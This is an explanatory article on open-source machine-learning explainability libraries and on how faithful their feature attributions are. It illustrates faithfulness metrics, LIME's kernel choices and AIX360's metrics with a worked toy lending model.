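# Open explainability libraries for machine learning and the faithfulness of their explanations

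## What explanations of a model are and what makes them faithful

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a sentence, and returns an output, usually a number or a category. Large models contain millions or billions of fitted numbers, and a person who reads through them learns almost nothing about why one applicant got a loan and another did not. Explainability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why a model gives the outputs it does. Explainability libraries are software packages that compute these explanations, and many are open, so anyone can download them, read the code and run them on their own models. These libraries nearly always return an explanation, but it may not be true of the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it is.

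### Models, features and kinds of explanation

A model's inputs are called features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die. The patient's age and existing illnesses are features, and the network's output for one patient is a prediction. Feature attribution, the most common approach to explanation, scores each feature by its importance. A global attribution describes the whole model, so age gets one score for all patients. A local attribution describes a single prediction, so age may score high for one patient and near zero for another.

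*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation more broadly, as any presentation of how a model reasons, works or behaves that a person can understand. It reviews 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that each introduced an explanation method. Most of the methods explained single predictions, and feature importance was the most common form of explanation.

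A post hoc explanation comes from a separate computation after training, for a model that nobody can read directly. The alternative is a glass-box model, such as a short weighted sum or a decision tree with few branches, whose own form shows how each feature enters the prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs checking like any other, so glass-box models should not be treated as faithful by definition. Their example is attention, the weights that many language networks use to mix the words of their input. Some researchers took those weights for a built-in explanation, but later tests cast doubt on it.

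### A small model to explain

It helps to have a model so small that anyone can check an explanation of it by hand. Let a lender score applicants with

f(x1, x2, x3) = max(x1, x2) + 0.5 · x3

and approve anyone who scores at least 1.2. One can think of x1 and x2 as two separate records of income, of which the lender counts the better one, and of x3 as repayment history, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The applicant in question has the values (1, 0.8, 1), so the score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the decision is "approve".

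In this invented model, the second income record is a backup for the first, and backups like this make real models hard to explain. The second record has no effect on the score as long as x1 is larger, and it takes over as soon as x1 falls below 0.8.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, stability and accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that both income records counted in favour of the loan. Most people would find this convincing, but it is unfaithful because the score would have been 1.5 for any value of x2 from 0 to 1.

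Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about people acting on explanations that are convincing but false, such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a plausible but incorrect account of what produced it. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could recognize errors by the highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model worked. So neither human approval nor human performance can measure faithfulness. Yet one in three of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed evaluated their method only by showing examples that looked reasonable.

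One explanation method can score higher than another on agreement with human judgment but lower on faithfulness to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer, and compared several ways of scoring words by importance. These included attention weights and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction. Attention agreed with the human markings better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets. On all seven, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than deleting attention's top words did. For movie reviews, the agreement scores were 0.417 for attention and 0.280 for LIME, and the average drops in confidence were 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME.

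Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when someone recomputes it or when the input changes slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure it by the largest change in the explanation across all inputs within a chosen small distance of the original. They also point out that an explanation can be perfectly stable but worthless, as it would be if every applicant received the same three numbers.

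A faithful explanation can also be unstable. The gradient, for example, lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For an applicant at (0.81, 0.8, 1) the gradient is (1, 0, 0.5), and for one at (0.79, 0.8, 1) it is (0, 1, 0.5). The scores are nearly the same, 1.31 and 1.30, but all the credit for income moves from the first record to the second. This is correct, because the model has switched records. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers assume similar inputs with similar outputs must get similar explanations, and treat any violation as proof of unfaithfulness. By that test, a correct explanation at a kink like this one would be judged unfaithful.

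A faithful explanation describes the model correctly, whether or not the model is accurate about the world. If repayment history did not help predict who repays, the lender's model would be a poor one, but reporting that x3 added 0.5 to the score would still be faithful. An absurd-looking explanation is therefore hard to interpret because, as Nauta and colleagues note, the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation method, and we can't tell which from the explanation alone.

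In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model for legal text on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without an added penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. Classification performance stayed the same, but the explanations, computed with the game-theoretic method SHAP, became less faithful on one of two measures in all five training runs. A control with scrambled word pairs had the same effect, so the content of the penalty was not the cause.

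Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always differ from the model on some input. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

### What it takes to remove a feature

Many explanation methods, and most tests of them, rest on a single idea: take a feature away and see what happens to the output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found it underneath 26 existing methods. The simplest version deletes one feature at a time:

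effect of feature i = f(all features) − f(all features except i)

The second term is difficult to define because most models need every input to run. "Taking away" x1 therefore means replacing it with another number, the reference value, which some libraries call the baseline and others the background data. For the lender's model, let the reference values be 0. Deleting x1 leaves max(0, 0.8) + 0.5 = 1.3, an effect of 0.2. Deleting x2 leaves 1.5, an effect of 0. Deleting x3 leaves 1.0, an effect of 0.5, and is the only single deletion that turns the approval into a refusal.

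These effects add up to 0.7, although the applicant scores 1.5 more than someone with zeros throughout. The missing 0.8 belongs to x1 and x2 jointly. Deleting both lowers the score by 1.0, but when only one is deleted, the other makes up for some or all of the loss. Some methods instead add one feature at a time to the reference values. That gives effects of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 2.3 because they count the same income twice.

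The deletion effects also depend on the choice of zero as the replacement value. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with a typical successful one who has 0.9 on every feature. The deletion effects are then 0.1, 0 and 0.05. For the same model and applicant, income record x1 now has twice the effect of repayment history, whereas with zeros it had less than half the effect.

Covert and colleagues list many more ways to replace a removed feature. A method can use a fixed default, such as grey for a missing pixel, or blur part of an image, which leaves large objects such as mountains visible. It can average the model's output over all the values the feature takes in the data, or only over the values that fit the remaining features. It can also train a new model without the feature, but then the explanation is partly about a different model. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging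 over the values that fit the remaining features is the only choice consistent with the rules of probability, but they concede that this average is hard to compute.

Replacement also produces unrealistic inputs. If the two income records nearly always agree in the lender's data, then an applicant with (0, 0.8, 1) does not exist. A formula still gives 1.3 for that applicant. A trained network will also return a number, but its training data included no such case, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes its behaviour there as extrapolation.

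Sara Hooker and colleagues had objected that when removing features lowers a model's output, one cannot tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unusual input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think that this objection is too weak, because for one particular trained model, the output clearly changed because the features changed.

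Their own objection is about what people expect an explanation to convey. A language model might be trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, one replaces the word with a special "mask" symbol and compares the two outputs. The symbol never occurs in the data for this task, so the model cannot have learned from that data what to output for it. Its output for the symbol depends largely on how the designers set up the model and on the random values it started training with. Every explanation then includes that output, but readers believe they are seeing what the model learned about words.

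Hase and colleagues propose training the model on inputs with missing features, so that such inputs resemble its training data. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It is sensible for a model still in development, but of little use for explaining one already in service. The other remedy is to replace the missing features with realistic values from a second model, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that someone then has to check the second model too.

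For images, at least, there may be no fully satisfactory reference value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs by first deleting the pixels each method rated most important. The ranking depended heavily on what replaced those pixels. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the image close to the network's training data.

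Even for a plain weighted sum, the explanation method that scores best on a faithfulness test provably depends on how the test changes the features. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the weight times the feature's value, so methods that rank features by that product score best. If the test adds random noise instead, the expected change depends only on the weight, so methods that look only at the weights score best.

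### Three formulas and a reversal

There are many formulas for faithfulness, and the general reasons why they conflict belong with the toolkits that compute them. Three are enough to show what is at stake. The first is infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues:

infidelity(φ) = E[ ( I · φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

φ is the list of attribution scores, and I is a perturbation, the list of amounts to subtract from the features. I · φ multiplies each amount by its score and adds the results, which gives the predicted drop in output. The rest of the inner bracket is the actual drop. E is the average over the perturbations the tester has chosen, and a lower value is better. The scores are per unit of the feature. Deleting x2 changes it by 0.8, so a contribution of 0.4 from x2 must be entered as 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

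Which explanation has the lower infidelity can depend on the choice of perturbations. Suppose each perturbation deletes x1, x2 or x3 with equal probability. The single-deletion effects (0.2, 0, 0.5) predict every drop exactly and have infidelity 0. The gradient (1, 0, 0.5) predicts that deleting x1 will lower the output by 1.0, when it lowers it by only 0.2, so its infidelity is 0.8² / 3, or about 0.21. Now suppose each perturbation lowers one feature by 0.1 instead. The gradient is then exact, and the deletion effects are wrong about x1, with an infidelity of about 0.002. Yeh and colleagues proved that, in general, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient as single-feature perturbations shrink towards zero, and corresponds to the single-deletion effects when whole features are deleted with zero as the reference.

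The other two formulas come from DeYoung and colleagues and apply to an explanation that simply picks out a set of features R:

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

They defined these measures for text, where f is the model's probability for the category it chose and R is a set of words. Low sufficiency is good because it means the chosen features almost reproduce the output by themselves, and high comprehensiveness is good because it means the output falls sharply without them. The results below are for the lender's model, with the score in place of a probability and zeros as reference values.

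| Features in the explanation | Score with only these kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with these removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| x2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| x1 and x3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| x2 and x3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If the explanation may name only one feature, x1 does better than x3 on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The first income record, x1, brings the score to 1.0 on its own, but x2 can replace it when it is removed. Repayment history, x3, contributes only 0.5, but no other feature can replace it. The two measures still disagree if the explanation may name two features, since x1 and x3 are the best pair on sufficiency and x1 and x2 are the best pair on comprehensiveness.

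Metrics of faithfulness can disagree even when they are calculated correctly and estimated precisely. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a model with four features on which any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. They explain this by arguing that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that one can assess accuracy only against a definite claim. An explanation that only names a feature, x1, doesn't make a definite claim. It could mean that x1 is enough to produce most of the model's score, or that the score would collapse without x1, and the first can be true when the second is false.

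The explanation could also be about the decision, which changes the answers again. The applicant would still get the loan without x1, with a score of 1.3, but would not get it with x1 alone, with a score of 1.0. If missing inputs are set to zero, approval requires x3 and at least one of the income records. None of the three formulas tests this requirement when applied to the score, though it may be what the applicant cares about most.

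People also read importance scores as claims about the world. Haufe and colleagues consider a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and an attribution method will then give age a substantial score. The score correctly shows that the model uses age, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that age is related to the disease.

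## The open libraries and what each contains

Most people use explanation methods through a library, whose defaults often fix choices such as the reference values before the user has thought about them. The best-known libraries were each built around one method or one kind of model. Later toolkits combined many methods under a single interface. In the table, "outputs" means the user supplies a function that returns the model's prediction for any input, and "internals" means the library must read or change the calculations inside the model.

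| Library | Maintainer | First release | What it provides | Access it needs | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Marco Tulio Ribeiro | 2016 | Local feature attributions | Outputs | BSD |
| SHAP | Volunteer team; begun by Scott Lundberg | 2016 | Local and global feature attributions | Outputs; internals for its faster versions | MIT |
| DALEX | Research group in Warsaw | 2018 | Attributions, plots of each feature's effect | Outputs | GPL |
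| InterpretML | Microsoft Research | 2019 | Glass-box models; also LIME and SHAP | Trains its own models; outputs for others | MIT |
| AIX360 | IBM Research, under the LF AI & Data foundation | 2019 | Rules, similar cases, contrasts, surrogates, attributions | Outputs or internals, by method | Apache 2.0 |
| Alibi | Seldon | 2019 | Rules, counterfactuals, attributions | Outputs, gradients or internals, by method | Business Source License since 2024 |
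| Captum | Meta | 2019 | Attributions for neural networks | Mostly gradients and internals | BSD |
| DiCE | Microsoft researchers | 2020 | Sets of counterfactuals | Outputs; gradients optional | MIT |
| Shapash | MAIF, a French insurer | 2020 | Attributions in readable reports | Outputs or internals, by model | Apache 2.0 |
| OmniXAI | Salesforce | 2022 | Attributions, counterfactuals, effect plots | Outputs or gradients, by method | BSD |
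| TransformerLens | Volunteer team; begun by Neel Nanda | 2022 | Readings and edits of a language model's activations | Internals | MIT |
| nnsight | Group at Northeastern University | 2023 | Readings and edits of a neural network's activations | Internals | MIT |
| circuit-tracer | Anthropic fellows and Decode Research | 2025 | Graphs of influence inside a language model | Internals | MIT |

### Access, licences and upkeep

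A library that needs only outputs works on almost any model, including one that a vendor runs on its own servers. But it cannot distinguish two models that reach the same outputs by different calculations. For example, the lender's max(x1, x2) always equals (x1 + x2 + |x1 − x2|) / 2. A program that evaluates the second expression does arithmetic on both income records every time, but the library would return the same explanation for both programs. Outputs alone therefore can't establish that an explanation is faithful if faithfulness concerns the steps of a calculation as well as its result.

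Methods in the same toolkit can require different kinds of access to the model. In a table on Alibi's page, Seldon, the company behind the library, lists anchors, a kind of rule, as needing only a prediction function. Integrated gradients, an attribution method for neural networks, needs a TensorFlow model, and the version of SHAP for decision trees needs the trees themselves.

The MIT, BSD and Apache licences let a company use the code in a commercial product. The GPL also allows commercial use, but anyone who distributes software built on the code must give recipients the same freedoms. Alibi used to have an Apache licence, but Seldon (2024) moved all future releases to the Business Source License on 22 January 2024, arguing that the old terms no longer matched the value of the software. Testing and other non-production use remains free, but production use requires a paid licence. Seldon's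 *Licensing FAQs* mention a limited exception for non-profit educational institutions.

Alibi's current versions are therefore not open source in the usual sense, although anyone can read the code. Seldon's Core software changed terms on the same day, and its licence text states that the Business Source License is not an open source licence. Under that text, each version of Core converts to Apache 2.0 four years after its release. *Explainers*, a documentation page for Seldon's commercial platform, still describes Alibi as open source. Users who need the older terms can stay with version 0.9.4, released in 2023 before the change.

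Development of Alibi has also slowed. Alibi's change log (2024) dates version 0.9.6 to 18 April 2024, and that version was still current in late November 2026. The software index Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the code in September 2025, so work had not stopped entirely.

SHAP is much more active. Its *Release notes* (2026) list version 0.52.0 on 28 May 2026, less than three months after the previous version, with more than 30 first-time contributors. Microsoft's InterpretML reached version 0.7.7 on 14 March 2026 (*github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7*, 2026), and Anaconda's *captum* page shows an update to the package on 17 April 2026.

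LIME, by contrast, has had no release since 26 June 2020, according to piwheels' *lime* page. The method has not changed and old code can still be correct, but the models and software used with it have changed, and several newer toolkits depend on the LIME package.

### AI Explainability 360 and its users

IBM Research built AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) on the premise that different people need different explanations of the same model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents the toolkit and arranges explanation methods in a small decision tree. The tree branches on whether the user wants to understand data or a model, one prediction or the whole model, and whether the model is already readable or needs a post hoc explanation. It also separates explanations based on features from those based on similar cases. Some branches end in a question mark because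 the toolkit had no method for them.

At a bank, for example, a loan officer checking an approval might look for similar applicants who also got loans. The tree leads the officer to ProtoDash, which picks out representative cases. For a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change, the tree leads to the Contrastive Explanations Method, which looks for the smallest feature values that would be enough to keep a decision and the smallest additions that would change it. For the lender's applicant, 0.7 on the first income record and 1 on repayment history would be enough for approval, with nothing on the second record.

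A bank executive who wants an overall picture gets a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. The tree matches people to questions, but it does not rank methods by faithfulness. The executive still needs to know how often the surrogate disagrees with the original model, and the loan officer needs to know whether the model gives similar results for applicants described as "similar".

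IBM's own case studies support AIX360's usefulness better than its faithfulness. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that used a language model to sort customer complaints. Experts found about 80% of the contrastive explanations for misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier approach resembling LIME. These ratings are evidence that the explanations were plausible, but not that they were faithful to the model.

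A lending competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO came closer to testing faithfulness. IBM entered a glass-box model of two rules with three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best models. Data scientists saw explanations without the model's predictions and had to work out what those predictions would be. Their accuracy made up 70% of the score and their speed the rest, and IBM's entry came first. People can do well at this task only if the explanation carries correct information about the model. However, IBM's model was already readable, so the result doesn't cover explanations of models that aren't.

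### The two metrics in AIX360

AIX360 also contains two automatic measures of explanation quality, faithfulness and monotonicity. For faithfulness, the program replaces one feature with a base value chosen by the user, records the model's output, restores the feature and moves on to the next. It then computes

faithfulness = −correlation(importance scores, outputs after each replacement)

The correlation is Pearson's, which runs from −1 to 1. A high correlation means the output fell most for the features with the highest scores in the explanation. AIX360 uses the probability of the predicted class as the output, but the lender's score can be used instead. Replacing x1, x2 and x3 in turn with a base value of zero gives 1.3, 1.5 and 1.0.

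The single-deletion effects (0.2, 0, 0.5) must score a perfect 1 because the metric performs the same deletions. The gradient (1, 0, 0.5) scores 0.40. The effects of adding each feature alone to an applicant with zeros, (1, 0.8, 0.5), score −0.68. These effects correctly measure what adding each feature does, but because the metric tests deletions, it rates them as worse than an uninformative explanation.

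It can also give a high value to a false explanation, because correlation ignores any constant added to all the scores. For example, (1.2, 1, 1.5) also gets a perfect 1. An applicant who read those numbers as contributions would conclude that the second income record added a full point, when deleting it changes nothing. The metric checks whether the scores rise and fall with the deletion effects, so it can't support a claim about the size of the scores.

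Small differences in procedure also affect the result. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes the faithfulness metric as removing features incrementally, and refers readers to AIX360 for an implementation. If this means that removed features stay removed, then removing them in order from the highest-scored feature lowers the lender's score by 0.5 for x3, 0.2 for x1 and 0.8 for x2. The correlation between the single-deletion effects and these drops is −0.40, so an explanation that was perfect when each feature was deleted on its own fails when the deletions accumulate.

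Monotonicity works in the opposite direction. The program starts from the base values and restores the features with positive scores, from least to most important, checking that the output rises each time. Arya and colleagues say the output should rise when the features independently favour the decision. In the lender's model no feature ever lowers the score, so restoring features in any order never makes the output fall, and even random importance scores would pass a check for falls in the output.

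These metrics were nevertheless unusual when IBM released them. Of the nine toolkits that Arya and colleagues compared in 2019, only AIX360 had any measure of explanation quality. Two years later, *A Systematic Review on Model-agnostic XAI Libraries*, by Darias, Díaz-Agudo and Recio-Garcia, listed the metrics in five libraries. InterpretML and DALEX had metrics for how well the model predicted, Alibi had metrics for confidence in a prediction and for how close to linear the model was near an input, and DiCE had no metrics.

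### One interface for many methods

DALEX wraps the user's model in a standard object so that any of its methods can explain the model, whatever software produced it. The methods include LIME, SHAP and plots of how the average prediction changes with one feature. DALEX can also measure the model's accuracy and fairness, and a companion dashboard called Arena shows several models or explanations together.

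OmniXAI also covers images, text and time series. The user passes in a model, some data and a list of method names, and can view the resulting attributions, counterfactuals and effect plots in one dashboard. Shapash focuses on presentation, turning attributions into plain-language labels and web pages for people who do not program.

A common interface makes it quick to compare models, as a test by Darias and colleagues shows. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a neural network to predict cervical cancer from 858 patient records, and applied the libraries to both. The two models had nearly equal accuracy, 88.8% and 87.4%, and in plots from DALEX, years of hormonal contraceptive use had the largest average effect in both. But years of smoking had almost no effect in the random forest and the third-largest effect in the neural network.

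Both accuracy figures make the models look better than they are, because only 6% of the patients had cancer. The random forest detected 6.2% of the cancers and the neural network 12.5%. The libraries still produced clear plots and rules for both models. Darias and colleagues ranked InterpretML first, mainly for its ease of use and its dashboard, but called the ranking subjective. They did not test whether any library's explanations matched the models.

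A simple interface can also hide choices that determine the answer. *ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) puts SHAP, LIME and DiCE behind the same command, which takes a single case and returns an explanation. The SHAP part uses an exact calculation for tree models and an estimate for others, and it selects the background data. This saves work, but a user who sees only the command has no reason to suspect that the choice of reference values matters. For the lender's applicant, that choice determines whether repayment history or the first income record has the larger effect.

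The shared output format can also mislead. An attribution and a counterfactual may be returned in the same kind of object, even though an attribution divides up a prediction and a counterfactual describes a different applicant. Even two lists of attributions may use different reference values or units.

Software can reduce the problem by recording how it produced each explanation. Alibi returns the method's settings with every explanation. SHAP version 0.52.0 added a log message for when the library uses only a sample of the background data it received. Python programs do not display messages at this level, "INFO", by default, so users have to know to look for it.

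### Shared code behind different names

Two toolkits are often guaranteed to give matching explanations because they run the same code, so a match is not independent evidence that an explanation is right. Darias and colleagues found that InterpretML, AIX360 and DALEX wrapped the original LIME and SHAP code, and that Alibi used the original SHAP code. IBM's developers confirm this for AIX360, and InterpretML's project page lists LIME and SHAP among the packages it builds on.

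These toolkits run the same program, so they should agree when given the same settings. Agreement shows that each wrapper passed the data along correctly, but the toolkits also share any errors in the program. In March 2025, SHAP's developers corrected wrong values for tree models with missing data under newer versions of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning package. Any toolkit that called the faulty routine would have returned the same wrong values.

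Changes in SHAP affect the toolkits. Version 0.45.0, released in March 2024, changed the format of its results for models with several outputs. InterpretML's developers then had to adapt their code, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*.

Hosted cloud services offer many of the same methods, sometimes through the same libraries. Arya and colleagues report that IBM built AIX360 into its Cloud Pak for Data platform, and Seldon's commercial platform uses Alibi. A paid service may therefore be no more independent of a free library than another free library would be.

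Matching results from two separately written programs would be better evidence that the code is right, but would not show that the method suits the question. Every correct program would show no change in the lender's score when x2 alone is deleted, even though x2 is a backup for x1. Detecting the backup requires a different method or a direct test on the model, such as deleting both records at once.

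### How people choose a method

People seem to choose explanation methods more for convenience than for evidence. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (*Position*, ICML 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project with explanation methods. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, and their 24 mentions of it covered 16 techniques. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice. Ease of implementation or good documentation was cited by 52.9%, popularity by 47.1%, and rigorous research backing by 29.4%.

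Only four of the 34 had trouble finding a ready-made implementation, so the libraries have largely solved that problem. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not evaluated correctness, and five of those assumed that the explanations were right because they matched expectations. The most common check, used by 44.1%, was comparison with expert knowledge, which tests only plausibility. A quantitative metric was used by 35.3%.

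About three quarters of respondents still thought the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that some practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

The sample is also small and heavily academic. Of the respondents, 70.6% worked in academia and 17.6% in industry, and the 29.4% who cited rigorous research were ten people. The survey is good evidence that unchecked explanations occur even among people who study the subject, but a poor basis for estimating how common they are in banks or hospitals.

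These figures exclude nine further respondents who had used only glass-box models. None of the nine had used a quantitative metric to check correctness. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this reasonable because they assume such models are faithful by construction, but Jacovi and Goldberg reject that assumption.

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 11% formally defined their goal, and 56% reported experiments on faithfulness. Feature attribution was the main subject of only 18%, although it dominated the survey of users.

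These percentages describe what papers claim, and a paper that claims to test faithfulness may test it badly. The researchers checked 25 of the more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. The collection also covers more than post hoc explanation, since Gemini classified half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by design.

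Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should put definitions, tests and practical uses ahead of new methods, though they do not want work on methods to stop. One objection they consider is that many current methods are so flawed that theory built on them would be wasted, and that researchers should try new ones instead. They reply that the foundations they want are clear goals and tests, which would apply to future methods too. Another objection is that quick experiments help practitioners sooner than theory does. They accept this but think relying on such experiments leads to more dead ends in the long run.

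The most serious objection is that deep learning methods worked long before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that explainability has no clear signal of progress, whereas in deep learning anyone could measure whether predictions improved. The lender's model supports their answer. One of AIX360's metrics gives a perfect score to a misleading explanation, and the other can pass almost anything, so a researcher who improved a method's scores on both would not know whether it had become more faithful.

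## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a prediction by fitting a linear surrogate that imitates the model near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They reasoned that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole can still behave almost like a weighted sum near a given input. The user or the library sets what counts as "near", and in the lender's model that choice alone can determine which feature ranks highest.

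### The algorithm

LIME treats the input as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a sentence. It then takes five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by deleting random parts.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the parts present, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting for more.
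5. Report the linear model's coefficients as the importance of the parts.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )² + Ω(g)

f is the original model, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy keeps. Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they select K with a standard shortcut called the Lasso and then fit the coefficients by least squares. The library's default is ridge regression, which puts a mild penalty on large coefficients.

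The weight π(z) comes from a formula called the kernel:

π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

D is the distance between the copy and the original input x, and σ is the kernel width. With a large σ all copies count almost equally, and with a small σ only the closest copies matter. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), which analyses the library's code, gives its kernel as exp( −D² / 2σ² ), so the same σ gives distant copies more weight in the library than in the original paper. KernelSHAP uses nearly the same regression with different weights.

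### The lender's applicant

The lender's model has only three features, so there are just eight ways to keep or delete them and no need for random sampling. The applicant is again (1, 0.8, 1), with zeros for deleted features. If all eight versions have equal weight, the best linear surrogate is

g = 0.2 + 0.6 · z1 + 0.4 · z2 + 0.5 · z3

where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't.

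| Features kept | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| x1, x2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| x1, x3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| x1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| x2, x3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| x2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| none | 0 | 0.2 |

The surrogate is wrong by 0.2 every time, including for the applicant whose prediction it is supposed to explain. A weighted sum can't represent one income record being a backup for the other, so the surrogate spreads the error evenly.

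The next table shows the effect of narrowing the kernel. The calculations use the library's kernel, with the number of deleted features as the squared distance. The width of 1.30 is the library's default for tabular data with three columns. R² is the share of the weighted variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces.

| Kernel width | Weight after one deletion | x1 | x2 | x3 | Surrogate's score for the applicant | R² |
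|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| 1.30 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.51 | 0.84 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

With the library's kernel, the most important feature changes from the first income record to repayment history at a width of about 1. With the original paper's kernel, it changes at about 1.4. At a width of 1.30, the paper's kernel therefore ranks x3 first, while the library's ranks x1 first.

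The coefficients are correct in each case, but they measure different effects. With equal weights, 0.4 is the average effect of deleting x2 across all combinations of the other features being present or absent. In the narrow limit, each coefficient is the effect of deleting that feature alone, and deleting x2 from this applicant's file changes nothing. An applicant who receives only a list of coefficients can't tell which effect they measure.

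### Text, images and tables

For text, LIME deletes words. An example in the library's files, mirrored on uithub, explains why a classifier gave a message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should lower the probability to 0.31, and the actual result was close to that. Both words come from the message's header and have nothing to do with atheism.

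For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and hides some of them. According to LIME's documentation, the defaults are 1,000 altered images, a kernel width of 0.25 and a distance based on the angle between the lists of ones and zeros that record which patches are visible. With these settings, an image with half its patches hidden has about half the weight of the original.

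By default, the version for tables replaces values instead of deleting them. It divides each numerical feature into four bins with equal shares of the data, then creates each sample by picking a random bin for every feature and drawing a value from that bin. The surrogate is fitted only on whether each value falls in the same bin as the input's value. The default settings are 5,000 samples and a kernel width, which controls how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance, of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. On average, a sample falls in a different bin from the input on three quarters of the features, and such a sample still gets about half the weight of one that matches on all of them. The "local" neighbourhood therefore covers most of the data's range.

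Suppose the values of each feature in the lender's data are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The applicant's three values then all fall in the top bin. With enough samples, LIME's default settings give repayment history a coefficient of about 0.25 and each income record about 0.27, although only the first income record affects this applicant's score. An applicant at (0.8, 1, 1), whose second record sets the score, would get the same three coefficients.

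*Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME also had trouble detecting which variables mattered locally in a model that follows different rules in different regions. The paper adds that LIME's usual sampling ignores how features depend on each other, which can make the explanations inconsistent.

### What the coefficients converge to

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on classifiers that used at most ten words from each product review and were simple enough to show which ones. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average for both decision trees and logistic regression. This test checks whether LIME finds the right features but not whether their coefficients have the right size or sign.

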